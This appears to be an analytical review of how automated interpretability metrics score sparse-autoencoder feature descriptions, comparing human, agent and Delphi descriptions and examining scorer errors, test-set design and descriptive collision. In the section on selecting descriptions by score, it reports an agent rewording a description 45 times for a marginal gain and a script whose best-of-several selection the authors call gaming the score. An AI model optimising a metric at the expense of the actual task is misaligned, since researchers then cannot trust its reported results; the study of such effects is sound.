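A clause that is true of every activating text can still lower a score if the scorer misapplies it. A small study by Parkhamchuk and Payne suggests that this happens in practice. Human experts' careful descriptions of SAE features, with qualifications and exact limits, scored far below simpler machine-written ones. However, the two sets of descriptions also differed in ways other than detail.

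### Human experts, an agent and Delphi

The study compared three descriptions of each of 27 features from one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Delphi produced the first from example texts in a single pass. The second came from an agent that could test its ideas on new texts, look at weaker activations, change the feature's activation while Gemma generated text, and score its own drafts. Interpretability researchers wrote the third after running similar tests by hand on Neuronpedia. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote both sets of automated descriptions and scored all three sets.

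The human descriptions had to cover most of a feature's activations in one or two brief sentences, allow for edge cases, set clear limits and mention any clear effect on the model's output. The mean scores were:

| Description by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.580 | 0.589 | 0.859 |
| Agent | 0.809 | 0.765 | 0.875 |
| Delphi | 0.851 | 0.788 | 0.875 |

The human description scored best on one feature, and the agent's and Delphi's descriptions each scored best on 13. If all three methods were equally good, the human descriptions would score best on at most one feature in only about one in 4,000 such studies. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the low human scores, but it could easily explain the gap between the agent and Delphi.

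The embedding scores, which don't depend on a yes-or-no decision about each text, are nearly equal. The human descriptions apparently identified the right subjects about as well as the others did, and scored lower only when a language model had to apply them. But a description with the right subject and a false condition could produce the same pattern.

Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scorer struggles with the qualifications that the experts needed to cover weak activations missing from the top examples. If so, the human descriptions should do worst on features with complicated patterns. The next table groups the features by how much of their total activation comes from a single token, and averages the three scores.

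| Share from the most common token | Features | Human | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 0.700 | 0.916 | 0.895 |
| 20% to 50% | 12 | 0.702 | 0.831 | 0.872 |
| 10% to 20% | 5 | 0.670 | 0.756 | 0.776 |
| Under 10% | 5 | 0.595 | 0.742 | 0.762 |

The human descriptions score furthest below Delphi's (by 0.195) in the first group, where a single token accounts for most of the activation. Those features should be the easiest to describe correctly and need the fewest qualifications. The groups are small, but the pattern suggests a problem that affects simple and complicated features alike, such as how the experts phrased their descriptions.

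### The "so far" case

For one feature, Delphi's description was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 0.975 on detection. A human described the same feature as activating on "so" or "thus" within "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" within "to date". That description scored 0.59.

If the test texts were similar for both descriptions, the scorer must have misapplied the longer human description, because the difference in scores is too large to come from the content. With equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, a score of 0.975 requires a sensitivity of at least 0.95, so nearly all the activating texts must have matched "so far". The human description includes that phrase and adds two others, so a scorer that applied it correctly would accept nearly all of the same texts. The score could then fall to 0.59 only if the true-negative rate were about 0.23. More than three-quarters of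 the non-activating texts would have to contain "thus far" or "to date", which is implausible for an ordinary sample.

The extra phrases may not have caused the mistake. In Paulo and colleagues' published detection prompt, the scorer's task is to identify texts that have a given feature, such as "male pronouns". Delphi's description fits that format, but the human one describes which tokens cause an activation, and detection texts have no marked tokens. A version such as "the phrases 'so far', 'thus far' and 'to date'" would keep both widening clauses but omit the token positions. Scoring it would show which part of the description caused the mistake.

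The prompt's solved examples could also teach a scorer to apply conditions inconsistently. One example describes words for American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". Its answer key accepts a text about a tackle and a guard, who play other positions, but rejects one about a defensive end. These answers fit neither a broad reading, in which any football position counts, nor a narrow one, in which only tight ends do. The matching example for fuzzing accepts a text in which "running backs" is marked. A scorer that follows these examples may ignore some narrowing clauses even if it understands them.

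### Other reasons for the low human scores

Some of the human descriptions may have been wrong. For a feature that the experts linked to grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, the human description scored 0.305 on detection and 0.265 on fuzzing. A scorer that guessed would get about 0.5. To get 0.305, this one must have marked non-activating texts as matches at a rate 39 percentage points higher than activating ones. Parkhamchuk and Payne found the description accurate when they tested it by hand, but the scorer's errors were systematic, so the description may have pointed to the wrong kind of text.

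Other descriptions concerned the model's output, which detection doesn't test directly. One described the feature as anticipating a next token related to applications and scored 0.55, compared with 0.855 for Delphi's description of the input. Paulo and colleagues also found similar features, including one that makes the model produce words about reputation. They argue that the effect of such a feature can be much simpler to describe than the inputs that activate it.

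About 15% of the features that Parkhamchuk and Payne examined were of this kind, which would be about four of the 27. If all four human descriptions lost as much as the one about applications, the human average would fall by about 0.045, only a sixth of the gap between the human descriptions and Delphi's.

Human descriptions did much better in two other studies. Paulo and colleagues compared human descriptions of 100 features with ones from Llama 3.1 70B. The median detection score was 0.74 for both, and the median simulation score was higher for the human descriptions (0.36 against 0.29). *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the research lab Transluce, compared human and automated descriptions of 100 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The human descriptions averaged 0.55 on simulation and the automated ones 0.61. The human expert in that study could see the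 scores and revise each description to raise them.

People can therefore write descriptions that score well, at least when they write for the scorer. The experts in the 27-feature study wrote for human readers and had to include edge cases and effects on output. Nobody varied the length and the number of qualifications separately, so we can't tell from the result how much either one lowered the scores.

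### The agent's shorter descriptions

The agent's descriptions were usually shorter than Delphi's, which tended to list tokens and activation values. The shorter descriptions scored only 0.042 lower on detection and 0.023 lower on fuzzing, so most of what Delphi listed probably added little. But the agent also had more evidence, which could have improved its descriptions enough to offset a loss from brevity, and its ideas were sometimes too specific, which could have hidden a gain.

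The most extreme case is Delphi's 89-word list of weekday markers and time ranges, which Parkhamchuk and Payne would replace with 14 words about temporal information in formal event announcements. They accept that the list is technically correct but object that it is impractical to read. They don't report scores for the two versions, and the shorter one wouldn't necessarily score higher. It removes the examples but adds a restriction, "in formal event announcements", that a scorer may be unable to check from a short excerpt.

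### Stronger scorers

If scorers struggle with detail, stronger ones should struggle less. Paulo and colleagues had three models score the same descriptions, with these median results:

| Scorer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

The smallest model did worst on all three tasks. Claude did better than the larger Llama only on simulation, the hardest task. A model like Llama 3.1 70B therefore seems strong enough for detection and fuzzing with ordinary Delphi descriptions. Claude Haiku 4.5 is newer than any of these models, so its failure on "so far" was probably due more to the form of the description than to a lack of ability.

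Training a scorer for the task can matter more than its size. Choi and colleagues trained an 8B model to predict activations from descriptions. Their automated descriptions got a mean simulation score of 0.61 with this scorer and 0.38 with a 70B model that wasn't trained for the task. That gap of 0.23 is much larger than the 0.06 gap between human and automated descriptions. However, the trained scorer learned from descriptions by a similar explainer, so it may have learned what that explainer's phrases usually mean without getting better at interpreting descriptions in general.

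Even good models have difficulty judging texts that only partly match a description. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) had several models rate whether texts expressed a description not at all, partly or clearly, and compared their ratings with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o mini agreed on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as no match and 79% of the clear matches, but only 45% of the partial ones. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, because GPT-4o's ratings may also be wrong. A description with several conditions probably creates more partial matches, because a text can meet some conditions and miss others.

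None of these experiments compares short and long descriptions. Researchers could test whether the scorer limits the benefit of detail by scoring a short and a long version of each description with both a weak and a strong model. If the long version's score rises more with the strong model, the weak model was probably failing to use some of the detail.

Shuffling descriptions between features, as Chen did, also shows how much a scorer uses them. An open 8B model's simulation score fell from 0.194 to 0.019, a little over half the commercial scorer's drop. Swapping a single clause could similarly test whether the scorer uses that clause. If "words for rain in weather forecasts" scores no better than "words for rain in recipes" for a feature that activates only in forecasts, either the scorer ignores the clause or the test texts can be scored equally well without it.

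### Details that help on only one test

A scorer may be able to use a detail in one test but not in another. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that often activates on "is". Its description, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scorer recognised the right verbs when they were marked. Without the marks, it rejected many activating texts and accepted other texts with similar verbs.

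Another description, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. Fuzzing only required the scorer to tell marked links from other marked text, while simulation required it to work out which part of each address activates the feature, which the description didn't specify. A few more words identifying that part might raise the simulation score a lot but could add at most 0.03 to the fuzzing score.

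### Selecting descriptions by score

An explainer that writes many descriptions and keeps the highest-scoring one will tend to settle on the style the scorer handles best. This happened with the agent as Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions. Its descriptions became more like Delphi's because the scorer gave that style higher scores. The tool for finding effects on output didn't help the agent's scores, and the agent rarely used it. In several runs the agent found a correct description and then made it worse while refining it.

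On one feature, the agent ran five rounds of tests and then, without investigating further, rephrased its description 45 times seeking a 2% improvement. Van der Ben and colleagues found that rewording has little effect on detection scores, so most of these attempts could gain little. If 45 equally good versions had scores with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best would typically score about 0.02 above the average by chance.

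A simple script that tried several strategies for each feature and kept the highest-scoring description beat both Delphi and the agent. Parkhamchuk and Payne regard this as gaming the score.

Choi and colleagues made this kind of selection the centre of their method. Their explainer writes many descriptions of each neuron from varied sets of examples, and a scorer picks the one with the highest simulation score. They then train the explainer on the winning descriptions and repeat the selection. Five descriptions of one neuron show how much the candidates can differ:

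| Main content | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" | 0.86 |
| tokens with certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| terms from technical information or official documents | 0.01 |

The highest-scoring of the five descriptions is a list of examples, a format many explainer prompts forbid. It scores well because the neuron apparently responds to letters, and the examples make that clear. Selection here rewarded specificity rather than length, since this description isn't the longest.

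The average score of the best description rises quickly with the first few attempts and then levels off along a power law. Some of the rise comes from chance. When Choi and colleagues tested the best of 25 descriptions for each of 100 neurons on new texts, the scores fell by 0.04 on average. That drop is small compared with the gap between good and bad candidates but large enough to hide a modest effect of length. The human expert in their comparison wrote about three descriptions per neuron, so part of the 0.06 advantage for automated descriptions may also come from the explainer's additional attempts.

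Selection can also favour descriptions that do well on one test and poorly on others. In a sample of the Transluce descriptions, Puri and colleagues found that the top tenth by simulation score did only slightly better than the whole sample at guiding a model to write activating texts, and did worse on purity. A description that leaves out one of a neuron's meanings would have low purity, because texts with that meaning also activate the neuron strongly. Selecting by simulation score may therefore favour a simple description of the main meaning over a complete one with several clauses.

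*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) argues that selecting descriptions by detection score pushes explainers towards generic ones that fit whole groups of features. About 100 other features in its collection share the label "plural nouns". The paper's argument about selection is theoretical, and it does not measure the effect. The "ab" neuron is a counterexample when descriptions are scored by simulation. Whether selection favours generic or specific descriptions probably depends on the available candidates and the test texts.

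*SAEExplainer* (2026) uses the feature's own activations to train an explainer, so the result depends less on how a scorer reads the description. In one example, a baseline described a feature as third-person singular verbs, but texts written from that description didn't activate it. The new explainer identified the word "Hates" in film titles, and texts written from that description activated the feature more strongly than any example on Neuronpedia. The more specific description was clearly useful here, but the test doesn't show whether it covers everything that activates the feature.

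### Scoring without descriptions

A low score can mean that the description is bad, that the scorer can't use it, or that the feature has no simple pattern to describe. A test by Paulo and Belrose helps to identify the last case because it involves no description. A judge sees five texts and looks for the one that doesn't activate the feature. That text activates some other feature and has random tokens marked, while the other four have their active tokens marked.

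Comparing accuracy on this test with a description's score narrows down the likely cause:

| Accuracy without a description | Score with the description | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The pattern is clear and the scorer can use the description |
| High | Low | The pattern is clear, but the description is wrong or the scorer can't use it |
| Low | Low | The feature has no simple pattern, or has too many meanings to show in four texts |
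| Low | High | The pattern is hard to spot in four texts, or the scorer is using a cue in the test |

When a description is highly accurate but scores poorly, people could apply it to the same texts the language model scorer was given. If they succeed where the model fails, the scorer is causing the low score.

Of the 56 features that Paulo and Belrose tested, human accuracy was above 80% for a third and below 30% for only one in seven. Most features therefore had a pattern that people could recognise to some degree. The language model's accuracy on these features correlated with fuzzing scores at 0.74 and with detection scores at 0.59. Squaring these correlations suggests that differences in how recognisable the features are could account for about 55% of the variation in fuzzing scores and 35% in detection scores. The rest would come from the descriptions, the scorer and noise.

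The judge must still be capable. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, barely above chance, so it would make most features look uninterpretable. Features with several meanings can also look worse than they are. Suppose a feature responds equally often to snow and dogs. In half of the questions, three activating texts would share one meaning and the fourth would have the other, so two texts would look out of place. A judge that guessed between them would be right 75% of the time overall, even though "snow or dogs" describes the feature perfectly.

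Paulo and Belrose also question the assumption that an interpretable feature must have a short description. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and tell which texts activate it. Some features may meet that definition but need a long description, or be impossible to describe.

This method could help test Parkhamchuk and Payne's claim that the features themselves set a ceiling on scores. The low human scores only weakly support this claim, since at least one of them came from a misapplied description. The script beat both automated methods, which suggests that neither had reached a ceiling, unless its advantage was noise. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* also reports that agents that refine descriptions through experiments improve prediction accuracy by 7.7% on hard-to-interpret SAE features.

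One of the descriptions in the 27-feature study, "function words in narrative text", scored 0.39 on detection. If judges could reliably find the odd text out for that feature, the description would be missing a pattern, and a more specific description might score much higher. If they couldn't, adding detail probably wouldn't help.

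## Whether the test texts reward the detail

Adding a true detail that the scorer understands may not change the score, because the test may contain no text where that detail affects the answer. Whether the test contains such text depends on what the scorer has to predict and which texts the researchers chose.

### Descriptions on which the tests disagree

To show how the tests differ, Paulo and colleagues picked four descriptions of Gemma 2 9B features that score well on one test and badly on another.

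| Main content of the description | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| verbs that link a subject to additional information | fuzzing 0.90 | detection 0.43 |
| web addresses with query parameters | fuzzing 0.97 | simulation 0.19 |
| logical operators and conjunctions | simulation 0.73 | embedding 0.43 |
| words for direction, movement or progression | embedding 0.74 | simulation 0.04 |

The first two descriptions appeared earlier as examples of details that help on only one test. The linking-verb description is vague about context. In both activating texts that Paulo and colleagues print, the active "is" comes right after "this". In one text that the scorer wrongly accepted, "is" follows a long phrase about preventing larger issues. Two texts are weak evidence, but if the pattern held, "'is' after 'this'" would be shorter and more specific than the original 15-word description. It could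 raise the detection score a lot, but the fuzzing score by no more than 0.10.

The description of conjunctions is 34 words long but doesn't include "plus", the active word in all three printed examples. The simulation scorer still identified the word. The embedding model, however, compares the description with the meaning of a whole text, and a sentence about potato bread has little to do with logical operators. Adding a topic to the description wouldn't help, because the three examples don't share one.

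The embedding model matched the movement description to most of the activating texts because they mention motion. The simulation scorer had to find the exact words, and in one text it marked "waited" and missed "to close down".

These cases fit the earlier expectation that details about tokens help mainly with fuzzing and simulation, and details about subject matter help mainly with detection. But all four cases are extreme, so they don't show how often the tests give such different scores.

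### Simulation on activating texts only

According to Paulo and colleagues, researchers have traditionally run simulation only on activating texts, although the usual mixture also includes random ones. Leaving out non-activating texts favours broad descriptions, as the earlier "stop" example shows. The feature activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". These are the simulation scores with only the two activating texts, and with all four texts, one of which is about a bus stop:

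| Description | Activating texts only | All four texts |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The broad description scores as well as the correct one on activating texts alone, because every "stop" in those texts activates the feature. The overly narrow description still loses points. Adding random texts would change little, since few of them contain "stop".

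Simulation on activating texts can still penalise some broad descriptions. If the description were "verbs", the scorer would also mark "raining", where the feature is inactive. The test detects a description that covers the wrong words, but not one that omits the context in which the right word activates the feature.

### When random negatives are enough

The possible gain from a narrowing clause depends on how many non-activating test texts fit the description without it. If the scorer accepts a share *q* of them, a clause that removes all these errors and loses no activating texts raises the detection score by *q*/2. The following shares are invented:

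| Description without the clause | Random texts that fit | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| the year "2001" | 0.1% | 0.0005 |
| food | 5% | 0.025 |
| plural nouns | 80% | 0.40 |

Adding context to a description can therefore raise its score against random negatives if the rest of the description covers something common. Most texts contain a plural noun, so "plural nouns in algebra" could score far higher than "plural nouns" for a feature that activates only in algebra. Adding context rarely raises the score if the description names a rare word.

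The choice of corpus also matters, because a clause such as "in source code" is useful only if the test includes source code. Van der Ben and colleagues compared scores for the same features on four corpora: Wikipedia, GitHub code and two collections of general text. Detection scores had poor stability across the corpora (0.15 on Pythia and 0.41 on Apertus). Some features may be specific to one kind of text, but that wouldn't easily explain why simulation scores also varied between the two general collections.

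### Negatives from similar features

Paulo and colleagues propose drawing negative examples from texts that activate features with similar decoder directions. As SAEs grow, one broad feature often splits into several narrower ones, and texts that activate one of them are good tests of another's description. These texts could also test exclusions. For example, "mathematics, but not algebra" would help a scorer reject texts that activate a separate algebra feature.

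In 2024, EleutherAI ran a test in which the negatives for each feature were the ten most strongly activating texts from each of its ten nearest neighbours. Detection accuracy fell from over 80% to about chance, and rose again when the negatives came from more distant features.

Some of the fall was an artefact, because EleutherAI didn't remove negatives that also activated the feature being tested. A correct description would lose points on these mislabelled texts. But even if half of the negatives were mislabelled, a perfect description would score 0.75, so the descriptions were probably too broad as well.

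*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this problem by using only texts on which the tested feature is inactive. Two language models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small, each wrote one-sentence descriptions and scored the other's. The table shows AUC for randomly chosen features of ordinary SAEs, averaged over eight models.

| Explainer and scorer | Random negatives | Close negatives |
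|---|---|---|
| Qwen describes, Mistral scores | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Mistral describes, Qwen scores | 0.76 | 0.68 |

The descriptions were the same in both columns, so the change in negatives caused the drop, which was between 30% and 40% of the margin above chance. AUC depends only on how the scorer ranks the texts, so a scorer that was simply too lenient or too strict wouldn't explain the drop.

The small lead of the first pairing also disappears with close negatives. The reason is unclear because both the explainer and the scorer changed between pairings. Still, differences between descriptions that appear with random negatives may not carry over to harder tests.

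The scores with close negatives are low enough that added detail could raise them substantially. However, the study didn't score longer or more specific descriptions of the same features, and some features may have no pattern that any description could capture.

### Features that share a description

A related problem is that one description can fit many features. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026), Jordan McCann counted how often this happens in a public collection of features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. Marks and colleagues had written the descriptions by hand for a study of how features work together.

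The 722 features have only 235 different descriptions. Of these features, 82.1% share their description with at least one other, and 40.3% share it with at least nine others. The most common description, "plural nouns", belongs to 101 features.

McCann also measured how well a description identifies its feature. With *N* features in total and *n* features sharing description *a*, the uncertainty that remains after reading a description is, on average,

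H = Σₐ (n/N) × log₂ n

After reading the description, a reader still has 2.85 bits of uncertainty, down from 9.50 bits. This is about the same as choosing among seven equally likely features, since 2^2.85 is about 7.

These figures count only exact matches. "Plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) count as different descriptions, so the overlap in meaning is larger than the overlap in wording.

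In other ways, the figures may exaggerate the problem. The 15 most common descriptions all concern grammatical number, gender or pronouns, so the collection doesn't look like a random sample of features. Of the 106 descriptions used more than once, 60 cover features in different layers, which a user can tell apart by location. But the 101 "plural nouns" features occupy only 18 locations, an average of about 5.6 in each, so location alone can't tell all of them apart.

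McCann expects machine-written descriptions to overlap even more, but hasn't tested this. Exact matches may be rarer, because machine-written descriptions are often longer. The human-written ones average three words, while the eight randomly chosen Delphi descriptions average 19. But longer descriptions can be worded differently and still mean nearly the same thing.

One of McCann's proposed remedies, dividing each detection score by the number of features with the same description, would reward extra length even when it adds no information. Adding a different meaningless word to each of the 101 "plural nouns" descriptions would make their adjusted scores 101 times as high.

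Detail could distinguish at least some of these features. The collection's optional notes for the "plural nouns" features mention algebra, scientific writing, several languages, and the prediction of "are" or "were". Adding a note to a description would often narrow it.

McCann didn't score the descriptions with the notes added, so it's unclear how much they would help. Only 70 of the 722 features have notes, and some notes overlap, such as "scientific contexts" and "scientific and coding contexts". One note about sentence position includes a caveat that the pattern may be spurious. Even a clause that divided the 101 features into ten equal groups would leave about ten in each.

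McCann proves that two features with the same description and the same activations on the test texts must get the same detection score. This is almost true by definition, and it doesn't apply if the test texts include contexts where the features activate differently. A feature that activates only in algebra should score poorly with the description "plural nouns" even when the negatives are random.

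McCann's other proposal, discrimination scoring, would test more directly whether detail separates features. It works in three steps:

1. Find the features that activate on the most similar set of texts to the target feature.
2. For each neighbour, collect pairs of texts. One activates the target but not the neighbour, and the other does the reverse.
3. Give the scorer the target's description and count how often it considers the target's text the more likely match.

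Discrimination scoring takes its close negatives from specific competing features, whereas Ma and colleagues choose theirs by meaning. A description that fits both the target feature and its competitor equally well would score about 0.5. McCann estimates that discrimination scoring with eight neighbours and four pairs for each would take about 32 times as much compute as an ordinary detection score. Nobody has yet reported results from discrimination scoring.

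### Testing all and only the matching texts

Researchers can also find the right negatives by generating them from the description. Huang and colleagues did this for the 300 high-scoring neuron descriptions mentioned earlier. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put each in a sentence. If the neuron stayed inactive on one of them, the description was too broad in that case. To find cases where the description was too narrow, the researchers searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each string fitted the description.

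This test showed the low precision and sensitivity reported earlier. The average F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56. Descriptions randomly assigned from other neurons scored 0, so the real ones contained information.

Among the 300 descriptions, the correlation between F1 and the simulation score was −0.1. The simulation scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, so a weak correlation isn't surprising. Still, descriptions with higher scores within that range didn't tend to be more accurate.

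Adding a narrowing clause doesn't guarantee high precision, as some of the published errors show:

| Description | Activates on | Stays inactive on |
|---|---|---|
| days of the week | "Wednesday" | "Thursday" |
| years, specifically four-digit years | "1959" | "2003" |
| proper names, specifically of mathematicians, scientists and artists | "Einstein" | "Stephen Hawking" |
| technology words, specifically about Linux and robots | "Raspberry Pi" | "Ubuntu" |

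Three of the four descriptions already include a clause beginning with "specifically", but that clause still covers cases in which the neuron is inactive. This test can reveal such errors because it uses strings chosen to fit the description.

The test is strict in that it counts any activation above zero, so some of the missed strings may have activated the neuron only slightly. It also uses different test strings for each description, so researchers comparing a short description with a long one would need to combine the two lists and score both descriptions on the full set.

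### Measures that miss broad descriptions

The formula used to score the answers also matters. The bias that Oikarinen and colleagues found in balanced accuracy affects other common measures too. The table shows how often scores fell on six of their 18 measures when the labels imitated a description that was too narrow or too broad, averaged over several vision and language settings.

| Measure | Too narrow | Too broad |
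|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| AUC | 95% | 59% |
| Correlation, top-and-random texts | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |
| AUC with the roles reversed | 53% | 100% |

The first three rows cover the measures most common in detection, fuzzing and simulation. All of them usually penalize a description that is too narrow but often fail to penalize one that is too broad, so adding a clause that narrows the description does little to raise its score.

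The reversed AUC tests how well the feature's activation separates texts that fit the description from texts that don't. Kopf and colleagues used such a test for their five-part descriptions. This type of test has the opposite bias. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests based on generated texts generally favour descriptions that are too specific. Adding a narrow clause could therefore raise a description's score on generated texts and lower its score on detection, and neither result would show whether the new description is better overall.

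Rare features cause most of the failures. In simulations with ideal neurons, every measure except sensitivity detected overly broad labels when the neuron was active on more than 10% of inputs. For rarer neurons, the changes in balanced accuracy and AUC shrank towards zero. SAE features are usually active on far fewer than 10% of inputs.

The researchers also checked which measures gave the highest scores to correct descriptions of neurons with known functions. Correlation on a uniform sample did best, averaging 0.88 out of 1. Balanced accuracy averaged 0.80, AUC 0.77, and correlation on top-and-random texts 0.66.

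Changing the formula doesn't help much if the test set stays balanced. In the earlier example of a feature active in 0.1% of texts, the broad and narrow descriptions would have these F1 scores:

| Test set | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary text | 0.16 | 0.62 |

The order reverses between the two sets, as it did for correlation. Researchers could keep a balanced set and adjust the result for how rare the feature is, but they would need an accurate estimate of the error rate on non-activating texts, which a small test can't provide.

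### Good scores for features of random networks

Average scores can also hide the effect of detail if many features need very little of it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models and on versions of them with random weights. The random versions had learned nothing about language except what was in the word embeddings that some of them kept.

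For the largest model, Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped. In a control that gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared, scores were close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider for small models, so the tests can sometimes distinguish the two.

A likely explanation is that a random network still treats each word consistently, so an SAE can find features for single words. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. In the random networks, most activation came from one or a few tokens, and features with less spread tended to score higher.

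Explainers often described these simple features in complicated ways. For one feature, the active word in all three printed examples is "tasks", but the description has 33 words and mentions responsibilities, professional contexts, proper nouns, suffixes and prefixes. For another, the active word is always "small", and the description covers adjectives of size and nouns "described in terms of their size". "The word 'tasks'" and "the word 'small'" would be better first guesses, though three examples don't prove that these features respond to only one word.

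Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar problem using SAEs in which some parts were limited to random values. The best interpretability score for these was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. Training does affect scores, though. Paulo and colleagues found a median fuzzing score of 0.55 for an entirely untrained SAE, compared with 0.76 for a trained one.

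If a feature responds to a single word in every context, naming that word is enough for a perfect score, which more detail can't improve. Heap and colleagues found that trained networks also have features that activate on many different tokens and still score well. Detail could matter more for those, so a comparison of short and long descriptions should report them separately from single-word features.
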